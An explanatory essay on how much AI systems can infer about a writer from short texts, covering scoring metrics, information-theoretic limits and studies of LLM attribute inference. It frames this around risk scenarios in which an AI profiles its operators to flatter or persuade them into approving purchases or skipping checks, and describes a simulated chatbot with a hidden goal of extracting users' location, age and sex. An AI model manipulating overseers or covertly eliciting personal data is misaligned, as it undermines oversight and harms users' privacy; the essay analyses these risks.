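# How much an AI could infer about a person from a short text

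## The claim, and how inference from text is scored

Author profiling means working out facts about a writer from what they wrote. Researchers have held competitions in it since at least 2013, mostly on guessing age and gender from tweets, and each task used to require its own program and its own labelled examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need neither. Developers train them to predict the next word of a text, which depends on who is writing. A nurse in Leeds and a law student in Lagos may finish the same sentence differently. A model that predicts well has therefore learned a good deal about authors, and anyone can ask it about a writer in plain English.

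Some accounts of AI risk rely on an AI's ability to infer what a person is like from a short text. An operator (a person who instructs, supervises or approves the work of an AI system) types such a text. The system uses what it infers to choose an approach, perhaps flattery for one operator and a lot of technical detail for another, and persuades the operator to approve a purchase, skip a check or leave a process running. In the stronger versions, the AI is a superhuman reader, meaning it draws more correct conclusions from a text than any person could, so the operator has no good way to tell how much the text revealed.

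*Language Models Model Us*, a study from the AI safety training programme MATS, gives a reason to take an AI's inferences about people seriously. A deceiver needs a good idea of what the listener already believes, because one unbelievable statement can end a long con.

The ability is informally called "truesight", a term that *Language Models Model Us* traces to Twitter posts by Janus, a pseudonymous experimenter with language models. In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen uses it to mean a model's ability to tell, from as little as a paragraph, an author's age, nationality and sex, and often the name of an author who has written a lot publicly.

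*Truesight*, a proposal for a proper benchmark, notes that much of the evidence for truesight is anecdotal. Someone pastes in two sentences, the model guesses their job correctly, and the story spreads. These stories show that a model can guess correctly, but not how often it does, because people don't post the wrong guesses.

### Five things to infer

An operator might write, "Can you redo the Q3 chart before standup? The colours were off again last time and I'd rather not explain that to the board twice."

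A reader might want to infer stable facts from these lines, such as age, sex, country, education or job. The spelling "colours" makes an American author unlikely, and "standup", a short daily meeting, suggests a software team. Opinions are harder to infer because the message doesn't mention politics or religion. A reader that names the operator's party is guessing from the guessed country and job. Personality means lasting tendencies, which psychologists usually measure with questionnaires on five traits, the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The message shows some irritation, but one irritated message is weak evidence of an irritable person, since the chart may have been bad.

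Intent is what the writer wants from this exchange. Here the writer seems to want a corrected chart and to avoid embarrassment, though a tester who wants to see how the system responds to criticism could have written the same words. Unlike age, intent can change from one message to the next.

Identification means naming the particular person or account behind a text. It differs from attribute inference, which is guessing a property of the author. A colleague might recognise the writer of the chart message at once, while a stranger with perfect judgement could infer only "probably not American, probably in tech". A language model can be in the colleague's position when the text is by a familiar author, meaning one whose other texts it has probably seen in training. If it names that author correctly, it can also draw on whatever it has learned about them elsewhere.

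These five are not equally useful to a manipulator, who would gain much more from knowing that an operator can't bear to look incompetent in front of the board than from knowing that they are a 34-year-old Canadian. *Language Models Model Us* tested demographics because suitable datasets existed, but described personality, credulity and trust as much more important and harder to measure. Research in general has also concentrated on inferences that are easy to check.

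### How short is short

Here, a short text is anything from a single message to a few hundred words. Sometimes one sentence is enough to infer where the writer lives. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, a city known for that manoeuvre. Towards the upper end, *Language Models Model Us* used about 300 words per author. Those words came from dating profiles, in which people try to describe themselves, so 300 words of instructions about a spreadsheet would presumably reveal less about their writer.

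Some of the best-known results come from much more than a short text. The Reddit profiles that Staab and colleagues tested averaged eleven comments each. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used people's complete ChatGPT histories, built up over months. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes what appears to be the same donated collection as 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users, or about 160 conversations each. Zaman and Garimella found most of the signal for gender and country in the first 5% of a history, which is about eight conversations for the average donor.

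How much an AI can infer depends heavily on the length of the text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, to name who wrote recently published stories. It succeeded with 13.8% of the stories under 500 words and 43.3% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about thirty stories, so the percentages are imprecise. The long-text findings matter for an operator who works with the same system every day and so leaves a long record, but they are poor support for a claim about a few lines.

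### Scoring a hundred guesses

Suppose 15 of 100 authors are aged 45 or over. A reader sees one text from each author and guesses whether that author is 45 or over. The results below are invented.

| | Author is 45 or over | Author is under 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader guesses "45 or over" | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Reader guesses "under 45" | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right, 10 plus 75 out of 100, or 85%. Precision is the share of "45 or over" guesses that are right, 10 of 20, or 50%. Recall is the share of the older authors whom the reader identifies, 10 of 15, or 67%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 (twice their product, divided by their sum), here 0.57. A reader could get perfect recall by guessing "45 or over" for everyone, or perfect precision by guessing it only for one obvious case, but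 neither approach would give a high F1. The base rate is how common the property is in the group, here 15%.

A rule that labels every author "under 45" without reading the texts would be right 85 times in 100, matching the reader's accuracy, but its recall for authors 45 or over would be zero. If 50 of the 100 authors were 45 or over, the rule's accuracy would drop to 50%, and a reader who still scored 85% would have learned a great deal from the texts. If the question were which city each author lives in, giving the same answer for everyone would be wrong nearly every time, and 85% would be remarkable.

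*Language Models Model Us* reports that GPT-3.5 guessed the gender of dating-site users with 86% accuracy, while always guessing the more common gender would have scored 50.4%. On sexual orientation it scored 67%, lower than the 93% it would have scored by answering "straight" every time.

Averages can hide the problem too. Studies that sort people into several groups often report a weighted F1, which averages the groups' F1 scores in proportion to their size. By that measure the rubber stamp scores 0.78, not far behind the reader's 0.86. On macro-F1, which counts every group equally, the scores are 0.46 and 0.74. Zaman and Garimella report a weighted F1 of 0.51 for age bracket, more than double the 0.23 that comes from always guessing the largest bracket. Yet the model they tested placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the correct bracket.

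The claim about operators depends on how much reading the text improves on guessing from the base rate. Most operators are adults with jobs, many of them presumably technical, and an AI system needs no text to guess that. When a property is rare, as an intention to sabotage would be, even an accurate reader can raise mostly false alarms.

Personality comes in degrees, so researchers usually score guesses about it by correlation, written r, which measures how closely the guessed and true scores move together. An r of 1 means they move together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they move in opposite directions. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.40 between language models' guesses and people's questionnaire scores. If scores follow a bell curve, guesses with an r of 0.3 put a person on the correct side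 of the average about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin flip.

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, found correlations no higher than 0.27 from interview transcripts. When the model read only 100 tokens of an interview (a token is a word or a piece of one), the correlation for most traits was below 0.06. The models looked more accurate on a lenient measure, mostly coming within one point of the true answer on a five-point scale more than 70% of the time. But always answering "3" would come within one point whenever the true answer was 2, 3 or 4. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was mostly below 0.10.

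A reader is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the guesses it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The Brier score rewards calibration by grading the stated probabilities as well as the top guess, and lower scores are better. If a reader gives "man" 80% and "woman" 20%, the squared errors add up to 0.08 (0.2² + 0.2²) when the author is a man and 1.28 (0.8² + 0.8²) when the author is a woman. Always giving each option 50% scores 0.50. When GPT-3.5 guessed whether dating-site users were over 30, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 53% for always naming the larger group. But its Brier score was 0.53, slightly worse than the 0.50 that *Language Models Model Us* gives for ignoring the text, because it assigned too much probability to its wrong guesses.

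A manipulator might care more about calibration than accuracy. If a system is right about only a quarter of people, but its stated confidence shows which quarter, the manipulator can tailor the approach to those people and treat everyone else generically. Desai and colleagues found something close to this in author identification. On recent public texts, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author 27% of the time with an average stated confidence of 17%, so it was underconfident overall. In the quarter of its answers where it stated at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time.

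### Where the right answers come from

All of these scores need a ground truth, which is the set of answers used to mark the guesses, and the source of those answers matters as much as the score.

Staab and colleagues made the answer key themselves. They read each Reddit profile, recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, from age to income, and rated their certainty. GPT-4 matched 85.5% of the labels about which they were at least "quite certain". The 520 profiles and eight attributes gave 4,160 possible questions, and 1,066 labels met that threshold, so the 85.5% covers only the roughly one quarter of questions that a human reader felt able to answer. A model that correctly inferred something the labellers had missed got no credit for it. Such a test can show that a model matches people at a fraction of the cost, but it is unsuited to detecting a model that infers more than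 people can.

Asking the writers about themselves removes that limit. *Language Models Model Us* took its answers from the users' own dating profiles, and Zaman and Garimella took theirs mainly from a survey. But people misreport. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* also lists fatigue and the wish to look good among the weaknesses of personality questionnaires, so even a perfect judge of character would sometimes disagree with the questionnaire and lose marks for it.

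*SPARC* (2026), which introduces its own dataset, describes two cheaper sources of data. The RedDust dataset labels more than 300,000 Reddit users by searching for statements in which they disclose things like their age or profession, so it over-represents people who talk about themselves. SynthPAI uses language models to write comments in the voice of made-up people, but one model may write a sixty-year-old as a stereotype that another model then recognises. *Language Models Model Us* summarises a 2024 experiment, supervised by Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, in which GPT-4 recovered the intended age of invented users 88% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored much lower on real dating profiles, at 66%, but the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed.

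When a test asks who wrote a text, the answers used for scoring are nearly perfect, because records show who wrote what. The difficulty is that tests pose the question differently. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) gave models a paper's title and abstract with five candidate authors, so a blind guess would be right one time in five. Desai and colleagues supplied no candidates, so a blind guess would almost never be right. Comparing percentages from the two tests therefore tells us little.

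In theory, a text of a given length can hold only so much information about its author, however clever the reader. Tests scored against human readers show whether machines can infer what people can. Self-reports and questionnaires show whether the inferences are true of the author, and tests with known authors show whether a machine can identify who wrote a text. Intent has the least ground truth to score against, because people with something to hide seldom reveal it in a survey. Deployed chatbots provide evidence of what systems in everyday use infer about their users, which may be less than they could infer. Only persuasion experiments test the last part of the claim, because they measure whether people changed their minds or acted differently.

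## How much a short text can say about its author

No reader, however clever, can get more information out of a text than it contains. Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, quantifies that limit. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

### Uncertainty before and after reading

Suppose a reader wants to know which of four age brackets an author belongs to, and all four are equally likely. Two yes/no questions settle it: one to rule out half the brackets, another to choose between the two that remain. The reader's uncertainty is therefore 2 bits. The general measure of uncertainty is entropy:

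H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

X is the thing being inferred, p(x) is the probability of each possible answer x, and Σ means adding up over all the answers. The term −log₂ p(x) is the surprise of learning that x is the true answer. It is 1 bit for an answer with probability ½, 2 bits for ¼ and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. Entropy is the average surprise, and it falls as the base rate becomes more uneven. In the earlier example, 15 of a hundred authors are aged 45 or over. The entropy of whether one of them is 45 or over is only 0.61 bits, because the answer is usually "no".

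Reading a text Y normally leaves some uncertainty. Conditional entropy is the amount that remains on average, and mutual information is the amount that the text has removed:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(x|y)

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Chodrow's *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains how to measure information in bits with a game of guessing a playing card's suit. There are four equally likely suits, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. Learning that the card is red leaves two suits, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the colour carries 1 bit about the suit. Learning that the card is a seven doesn't narrow down the suit, so the face value carries 0 bits about it. Similarly, an operator's spelling may carry information about which country they come from but none about their age.

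### What reasoning cannot add

A guess about an author comes at the end of a chain. The author has some property V and writes a text Y, and the reader turns Y into a guess V̂. If the text is the reader's only link to that author, the data processing inequality applies:

I(V;V̂) ≤ I(V;Y)

A reader's guess about the author can't contain more information about the author than the text does. This limit holds no matter how long the reader thinks about the text or how many copies of itself it gives the text to.

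Mutual information measures how much a text would tell a reader who knew exactly how likely each kind of person is to write each possible text. No real reader knows this, so training and intelligence can still help. A model that has read billions of pages may have learned that some turn of phrase is more common among people in their sixties, and so infer more from a message than a person would, though never more than the limit set by mutual information.

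Fano's inequality turns missing information into errors. With M possible answers and an error rate Pₑ, it states:

H(V|V̂) ≤ H₂(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(M − 1)

H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes/no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains the intuition behind the inequality. To resolve the uncertainty that remains after a guess, we first ask whether the guess is right, a question with an entropy of H₂(Pₑ) bits. If the guess is wrong, we must also find out which of the other M − 1 answers is true.

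If a text carries 0.5 bits about which of the four age brackets its author belongs to, the data processing inequality implies that any reader still has at least 1.5 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty. At an error rate of 35%, the right-hand side of Fano's inequality is 0.93 + 0.35 × 1.58, or 1.49, just below the required 1.5. Every reader must therefore be wrong at least about 35% of the time. Guessing without the text would be wrong 75% of the time, so half a bit can reduce errors a lot. A full bit would lower the minimum error rate to about 19%.

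### Measured scores in bits

The same inequality can be used to calculate the least information a text must have carried for a reader to achieve a known error rate. For a yes/no question with equally likely answers, that minimum is 1 − H₂(Pₑ) bits, where Pₑ is the error rate. A reader who is right 85% of the time has gained at least 0.39 bits. The minimum is this low because the reader doesn't know which 15 of every 100 guesses are wrong, so every guess is uncertain.

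The table applies this to the hundred invented authors and to GPT-3.5's guesses about dating-site users, which *Language Models Model Us* reported.

| Question and reader | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with the text | Uncertainty before reading | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 or over? Reader with 10 correct and 10 false alarms | 85% | 85% | 0.61 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 45 or over? Always "no" | 85% | 85% | 0.61 bits | 0 bits |
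| Gender, GPT-3.5 | 50.4% | 86% | 1 bit | at least 0.42 bits |
| Over 30, GPT-3.5 | 53% | 66% | nearly 1 bit | at least 0.07 bits |
| Sexual orientation, GPT-3.5 | 93% | 67% | about 0.4 bits | accuracy alone guarantees none |

The two readers are both right 85% of the time, but they gain different amounts of information. Always answering "no" provides no information about the author's age. The reader who uses the texts gains 0.14 bits, because a guess of "45 or over" from that reader raises the chance that the author is that old from 15% to 50%.

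Personality scores need another conversion. If the guessed and true scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, the information is:

I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

A correlation (r) of 0.3 gives about 0.07 bits of information about a trait and narrows the range of likely scores by 5%. Earlier studies found correlations of 0.25 to 0.40 for language models, which correspond to 0.05 to 0.13 bits per trait. In the interview study by Zhu and colleagues, correlations from 100 tokens were mostly below 0.06, which corresponds to less than 0.003 bits.

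A manipulator who wants to know whether an operator is more anxious than average would get even less information, because splitting a score into "above" and "below" discards some of it. At r = 0.3, the yes/no answer carries only about 0.03 bits.

### Thirty-three bits for a name

Identifying one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits of information (log₂ 8,000,000,000). Each bit halves the number of people who could have written the text. The digital rights group EFF calculated that a star sign gives 3.6 bits, a birthday without the year gives 8.5, and living in Moscow gave 9.3 at 2007 population figures. Overlapping facts don't simply add up. A star sign adds 0 bits if the birthday is already known, because the birthday determines the star sign.

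A few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone within one country. The mathematician Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, puts an American's postcode, sex and full date of birth at 29.7 bits in total, more than the 28 to 29 bits needed to pick out one person from the US population. If an AI system knows that one of a company's 50 employees wrote an instruction, it needs fewer than 6 bits to identify the writer.

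Even a short text can easily hold the 33 bits needed to identify any living person. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, analysed about 31 million tweets and estimated that each new word carried around 6.6 bits, even for a reader who had the user's earlier tweets. At that rate, the 25-word request to redo the Q3 chart before standup holds about 165 bits, five times as many as needed, but most of them are about the chart. A message's length sets only a very loose limit on what it can reveal about its writer, and its subject matters far more.

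Short texts in which people talk about themselves vary widely in how much they reveal. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) collected Reddit posts, some of them synthetic, and chatbot conversations. The texts averaged 139 words and four personal details. Annotators estimated how many people in the world matched the details in each text, and their estimates ranged from 56 million people to one. The least revealing text therefore gave about 7 of the 33 bits needed to identify one person in the world, and the most revealing gave all 33.

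Zheng and colleagues also built a method, BRANCH, that lets a language model make such estimates. The model puts the details in order, decides which depend on which, estimates how common each one is given the others, and multiplies the results. For example, if social anxiety affects 10% of people in general but 50% of autistic people, a writer who mentions autism adds only 1 bit by also mentioning social anxiety, rather than 3.3. With OpenAI's o3-mini, BRANCH came within a factor of five of the annotators' figure for 73% of the test documents. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) points out that software could use this estimate as a target when optimising prompts, since the method needs only the text and returns a single number. The method counts only stated facts that have population statistics, so its estimate leaves out anything a writer reveals through style alone.

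*33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), a commentary from the think tank ITIF, objects that campaigners misuse the 33-bit figure to argue that virtually all information identifies people. The objection has some force, because even after 33 bits reduce the candidates to one, the reader still needs a record that ties those facts to a name. Zheng and colleagues similarly caution that when their counts show only one person matching a post, a friend who knows about the events in it could recognise the writer, but a stranger on the internet usually could not.

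### Rare details, outside records and questions

The limit has gaps, and a manipulator could use all of them.

Mutual information is an average over all the texts that authors might write. Suppose again that texts carry an average of 0.5 bits about four equally likely age brackets. One text in four could state the author's age while the rest carry no information about it. A reader would then guess the wrong bracket for 56% of all authors, much worse than the 35% minimum, but would never be wrong about those who gave their age.

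In *Handedness, introversion, height, blood type, and PII*, Cook (2017) estimates that about one adult in 2,000 is over 6 feet 5 inches. Learning whether a random author is that tall provides only 0.006 bits of information on average, because the answer is nearly always no, but an author who mentions being that tall reveals 11 bits. Cook finds 16.7 bits in his example tweet, enough to narrow the author down to about one person in 107,000.

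US health privacy rules take account of such cases. They let organisations keep the first three digits of a patient's postcode unless fewer than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover (Cook, 2017, *Quantifying the information content of personal data*). The rules limit the most that the digits can reveal about anyone, rather than the average, because the digits could reveal much more than average about a patient in a sparsely populated area.

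A single text can also give a reader real information about its author and still leave the reader less certain than before. Diaz, Troncoso and Danezis (2007) showed this for systems that hide who is sending messages to whom. For example, a reader who is at first 85% sure that an author is under 45 has 0.61 bits of uncertainty. If the author then mentions a grandchild, the odds might move to fifty-fifty, which raises the uncertainty to one bit.

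An operator's instructions might include a revealing sentence such as "I can't go through another audit like the one in March," but most contain nothing like it. An AI system that reads a single message from a chosen operator will probably not find such a sentence, while one that reads thousands of messages from hundreds of operators can wait for one to appear and then focus on its author.

The data processing inequality holds, in Chodrow's words, "in the absence of additional information sources", so a reader with outside knowledge may infer more than the text alone allows. An operator who writes "sorry, my train got stuck outside the station again" tells a stranger only that the writer travels by train. Railway delay records could narrow that to one line, and a staff address list to one person. Neither source would identify the writer without the message. Two sources together can reveal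 more than the sum of what each reveals alone, so counting only the bits in the text can understate the risk. A model already has outside knowledge about a familiar author, and tests of author identification have to allow for it.

Bagrow and colleagues studied how much other people's words reveal about a person, using tweets from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts that each mentioned most often. They estimated how often an ideal predictor could get a user's next word right, which is very different from knowing what the user is afraid of. With tweets from enough of the user's contacts, the figure levelled off at about 61%, and adding the user's own past tweets raised it only to 64%. The researchers concluded that a platform could keep about 95% of the achievable accuracy for someone who had deleted their account. But tweets from randomly chosen strangers reached 51%, so most of the 61%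 comes from the English language and the day's news, and only about ten points are specific to the person's own circle.

Even text from people with no social tie to a user can help predict what that user writes. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes a study of nearly 6,000 Twitter users by Chen and colleagues. The combined text of the top three people who had merely been in the same places as a user gave a predictability of about 20%. That is well below the predictability from the user's own tweets, and some of it must again come from shared language.

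In a conversation, an AI system can also ask questions, so it isn't limited to what the author happened to write. Scarlett and Cevher show that reliably picking out one of M possibilities takes roughly log₂ M yes/no answers. In an ideal game, two questions would find the right age bracket and 33 would find anyone on Earth. Earlier answers help the asker choose questions that split the remaining candidates evenly. An unlikely answer, such as "yes" to being over 6 feet 5 inches tall, can give far more than 1 bit of information, but a yes/no question never gives more than 1 bit on average.

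People sometimes give false answers, which makes identifying them take more questions. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 15% chance of being false, it carries at most 0.39 bits on average, and finding one person among 8 billion takes at least 84 questions instead of 33. Few operators would answer that many questions from a spreadsheet assistant. Open questions can reduce the number needed, because free-text replies can average far more than 1 bit. An assistant could reasonably ask, "Who is the chart for, and what went wrong last time?", and the reply may reveal who the operator answers to and what embarrassed them. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that steers conversations in this way.

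Questioning seems the most important of these gaps for the claim about operators, because any system that holds a conversation can ask for more text. Finding a rare detail takes luck, and using outside records requires access to them.

### The best possible reader

All of this assumes that somebody knows how much information a text carries. For ordinary prose, nobody does.

An ideal reader uses everything in the text correctly. For a yes/no question, it knows the exact probability of each answer given the text and picks the likelier one. If 100 texts each make it 70% likely that the author is a woman, this reader answers "woman" every time and gets about 30 wrong. Greater intelligence would not remove those errors. Statisticians call this reader's error rate the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama,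 2025) is about estimating this rate, which is difficult because the calculation needs exact probabilities that nobody has in practice.

Human opinions are a risky substitute. Ushio and colleagues describe an attempt to estimate the lowest possible error on a well-known set of small pictures from about 50 human labels per picture. An existing image model had already achieved a lower error than this estimate. The labelers had seen shrunken pictures, while the original labels came from full-size versions, and the labelers were more uncertain than the true labels warranted. Asking fifty people to guess an author's age from a message would carry the same risk, because it would measure how uncertain people are rather than how uncertain an ideal reader would have to be.

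Well-calibrated probabilities are also not enough to show how accurate the best possible reader could be. In the group where 15% of authors are 45 or over, a model that reports "15%" for every text is perfectly calibrated. Even if every author had stated their age in the first line, anyone who took the model's probabilities for the true ones would conclude that the best possible reader errs 15% of the time.

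Another reason to doubt that current readers are near the limit is that Shannon's measure counts everything a reader with unlimited computing power could extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, these contain information about the sender's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them, but to any practical reader they are noise. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information as how much an observation can reduce uncertainty when predictions are limited to a given class of methods. Computation, such as decryption, can increase usable information.

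*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes this further and treats the data processing inequality, the rule that processing can't increase information, as one of three seeming paradoxes. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of its games without any human data. This paper and the work of Xu and colleagues leave the inequality intact for a reader with unlimited computing power, but they undermine the inference that a text contains no information because current readers find none. Operators' comma habits and choice of small words may hold traces of their age or fears that no person would notice or know how to weigh.

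Research on the predictability of English offers some evidence on whether better readers keep finding more in a text. Shannon had people guess the next letter in a passage, and he thought that seeing more than about 100 preceding characters hardly helped. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the exercise with language models. On web text, the models' predictions were still improving at around 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, so the apparent limit had come from the human readers. But the new gains came from long texts, and at 100 characters the models' results still fell within the range Shannon had worked out from human guessers. Predicting letters isn't the same as profiling authors, and the models were small, but this gives a little support to the view that an AI would need more than a few lines to read better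 than people do.

Some limits hold for every reader. If an operator can only click "approve" or "reject", the choice carries at most 1 bit of information on average, although the timing of the click may add more. If operators of every age write "Looks good, thanks" equally often, no reader can infer age from those words. Researchers could check this for stock phrases by counting who uses them, but not for longer messages, because nearly all of those are unique. The 35% error rate also follows with certainty from the 0.5 bits, but the 0.5 bits in that example were invented.

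Measured accuracy gives only a minimum for how much a text reveals about its author. GPT-3.5's 86% accuracy means that, apart from sampling error, those dating profiles carried at least 0.42 bits about gender. A better reader might have found more, up to the full bit. Likewise, the 0.07 bits for a personality trait is what past models extracted, scored against questionnaires that are themselves unreliable, so it is not an upper limit on what a text can reveal about someone's character.

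## Tests scored against human readers

Most later work on attribute inference by language models borrows its prompts or its list of attributes from an October 2023 paper by Staab and colleagues. Their dataset, PersonalReddit, contains 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Two of the researchers spent a combined 112 hours over one week labelling the profiles. They could search online for the harder cases, and they saw which subreddit, or forum, each comment came from.

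The models received only the comments and their dates. Each model was prompted to act as an expert investigator in a guessing game, reason step by step and give three guesses for each attribute. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. The first guess from Llama 2 7B, a small open model, matched 51% of the time.

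| Attribute | Profiles with a scored label, out of 520 | GPT-4's first guess matched |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

Sex accounts for about a quarter of the labels and raises the average. Weighting the eight attributes equally gives 81%. Some attributes are also easier to guess blindly than others, because sex had two options, income had five, and location was free text. An age counted as correct if it was within five years of the label.

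Memorized training data probably doesn't explain these scores. The researchers gave most of the models the openings of 720 longer comments and asked them for the rest. The models reproduced little beyond famous jokes, web addresses and the like.

### Hook turns and harder clues

In a hook turn, a driver turning right pulls over to the left and waits there for the lights to change, which keeps the tram tracks clear. Locating the commuter who complained about a hook turn took local knowledge rather than a long chain of reasoning. The comment is invented, because Staab and colleagues protected the Reddit users by publishing only synthetic examples modelled on real comments.

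The labellers rated the difficulty of each inference from 1 to 5. At level 1 the writer states the fact outright, as in "I am 19 years old". At level 2 the fact is plain from context, as when someone mentions a pregnant wife. Level 3 takes some reasoning, such as working out that a person who finished high school five years ago is probably in their early twenties. Level 4 usually needs a web search but less reasoning. One example is inferring that a Swiss student who had to do "RS" before university is male, because RS means recruit school, which is compulsory only for men. Level 5 takes considerable effort even with a search engine, such as identifying a city from two street names that cross. About three quarters of the labels were at level 1 or 2, so most of the test involved facts the writers had stated or nearly stated.

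The researchers then tried to remove the obvious clues with a commercial Microsoft tool, which replaced the names, places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers it detected with asterisks. GPT-4 then guessed again. This test covered location, age, occupation, place of birth and income.

| Difficulty | Labels | Original text | Anonymised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: stated outright | 187 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
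| 2: plain from context | 174 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3: some reasoning | 95 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4: web search | 38 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5: search and considerable effort | 13 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Anonymisation reduced overall accuracy on these five attributes from 81% to 54%. Accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%, which is still high given that the software tried to delete every place name. Local slang and habits survive this kind of editing. At level 5, the number of correct answers fell only from nine to eight out of 13. The paper emphasises how small this drop is, but 13 labels are too few to show much.

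Leaving names and places out of a message therefore protects an operator less than they might think. This applies only if the message contains personal clues, and the Reddit comments were chosen because they probably had some.

### What the 85% leaves out

Staab and colleagues kept only comments from 381 subreddits that were likely to reveal personal attributes, such as r/houston, r/breastfeeding and r/beards. To build the list, they asked GPT-4 which forums people with a given attribute tend to use, then trimmed its suggestions by hand. This filter reduced more than a billion posts to about 50 million comments by 1.6 million users. The goal in the labelling instructions was a set of profiles containing personal information, at varying levels of difficulty. Messages that an operator writes about a spreadsheet have not been selected for personal information in this way.

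The test also covers only the quarter of possible questions that a human reader felt able to answer. The labellers were "quite certain" of someone's income in 40 of the 520 profiles, and of their age in 120. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 matched 912 of the 1,066 scored labels. If it got all the other 3,094 questions wrong, its accuracy across the whole set would be 22%, and if it got them all right, 96%. Neither extreme is believable. Even blind guesses at people's sex, for example, would be right about half the time. But the study has no data that would narrow the range, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 would be right about a random person.

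A side test in the same paper gives some idea of the effect of selection. An author-profiling competition had collected 100 tweets from each of several thousand people, half of them men and half women. GPT-4 guessed the gender of 1,900 of them, and no labeller had removed the people who were hard to read. It was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the best specialised program in the competition. But its error rate was more than four times as high as on the Reddit profiles, where it matched 97.8% of the labels for sex. Tweets and Reddit comments differ in other ways, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

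Other details of the study favour GPT-4. When two labellers were both at least quite certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 answers, or about 90%. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222, so some of its apparent mistakes were probably ambiguous cases or human errors. The labellers could infer 51 answers only because they saw the name of the subreddit, and GPT-4 inferred many of these without seeing it. This is the study's best evidence of GPT-4 inferring more from a text than a person did, though it comes from a small number of cases.

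The cost comparison is stronger. GPT-4 went through all 520 profiles in under half an hour for about $20, roughly four cents each, while the researchers valued the human labour at about $2,250. An AI system that reads no better than an attentive stranger could still read every message from every operator that closely, which no human manipulator could afford to do.

### A chatbot that asks questions

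In these tests, GPT-4 read text that people had already written. Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that could ask users for more information. Its visible task was to be good company, while its hidden task was to find out where the user lived, their age and their sex. Each turn, it wrote private notes on what it had learned so far, a friendly reply ending in a question, and its reason for asking.

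The researchers thought it unethical to try this on real people, so GPT-4 played the users as well. It was given 20 invented profiles and told not to reveal the three facts directly. In one conversation the user was a 31-year-old software engineer in Zurich. The chatbot claimed to live in Toronto and asked about coding habits, then cold weather, then winter traditions. The user mentioned alpine peaks, then clearing a foot of snow from the driveway, and then fondue and Glühwein at the Christmas market. By then the chatbot had written in its notes that the user lived in a mountainous part of Europe. It also took the snow-clearing and the word "mate" as signs that the user was a man, which happened to be correct.

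Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time overall, with 60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex. The location result is impressive given the number of possible places, but the result for sex is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

The simulation shows that GPT-4 could, in 2023, keep a hidden goal through a long chat, track what it knew and choose its next question accordingly. It doesn't show how much real people would give away, because the simulated users were told to be specific and personal, whereas a busy operator might answer "fine, thanks". GPT-4 may also have planted stereotyped clues, such as the snow shovel, and then recognised them, which is a risk with any model-written text. There was no comparison chatbot that simply chatted, so the 59.2% doesn't show how much the questions added.

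*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), whose title states its main conclusion, reports a later experiment of this kind with real people. The researchers randomly assigned 502 participants to one of twelve chatbots, built from four sets of instructions and three language models, and analysed what the participants disclosed. Because the assignment was random, differences in disclosure can be attributed to the chatbot, which no simulation can establish for human behaviour.

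### Invented authors and newer models

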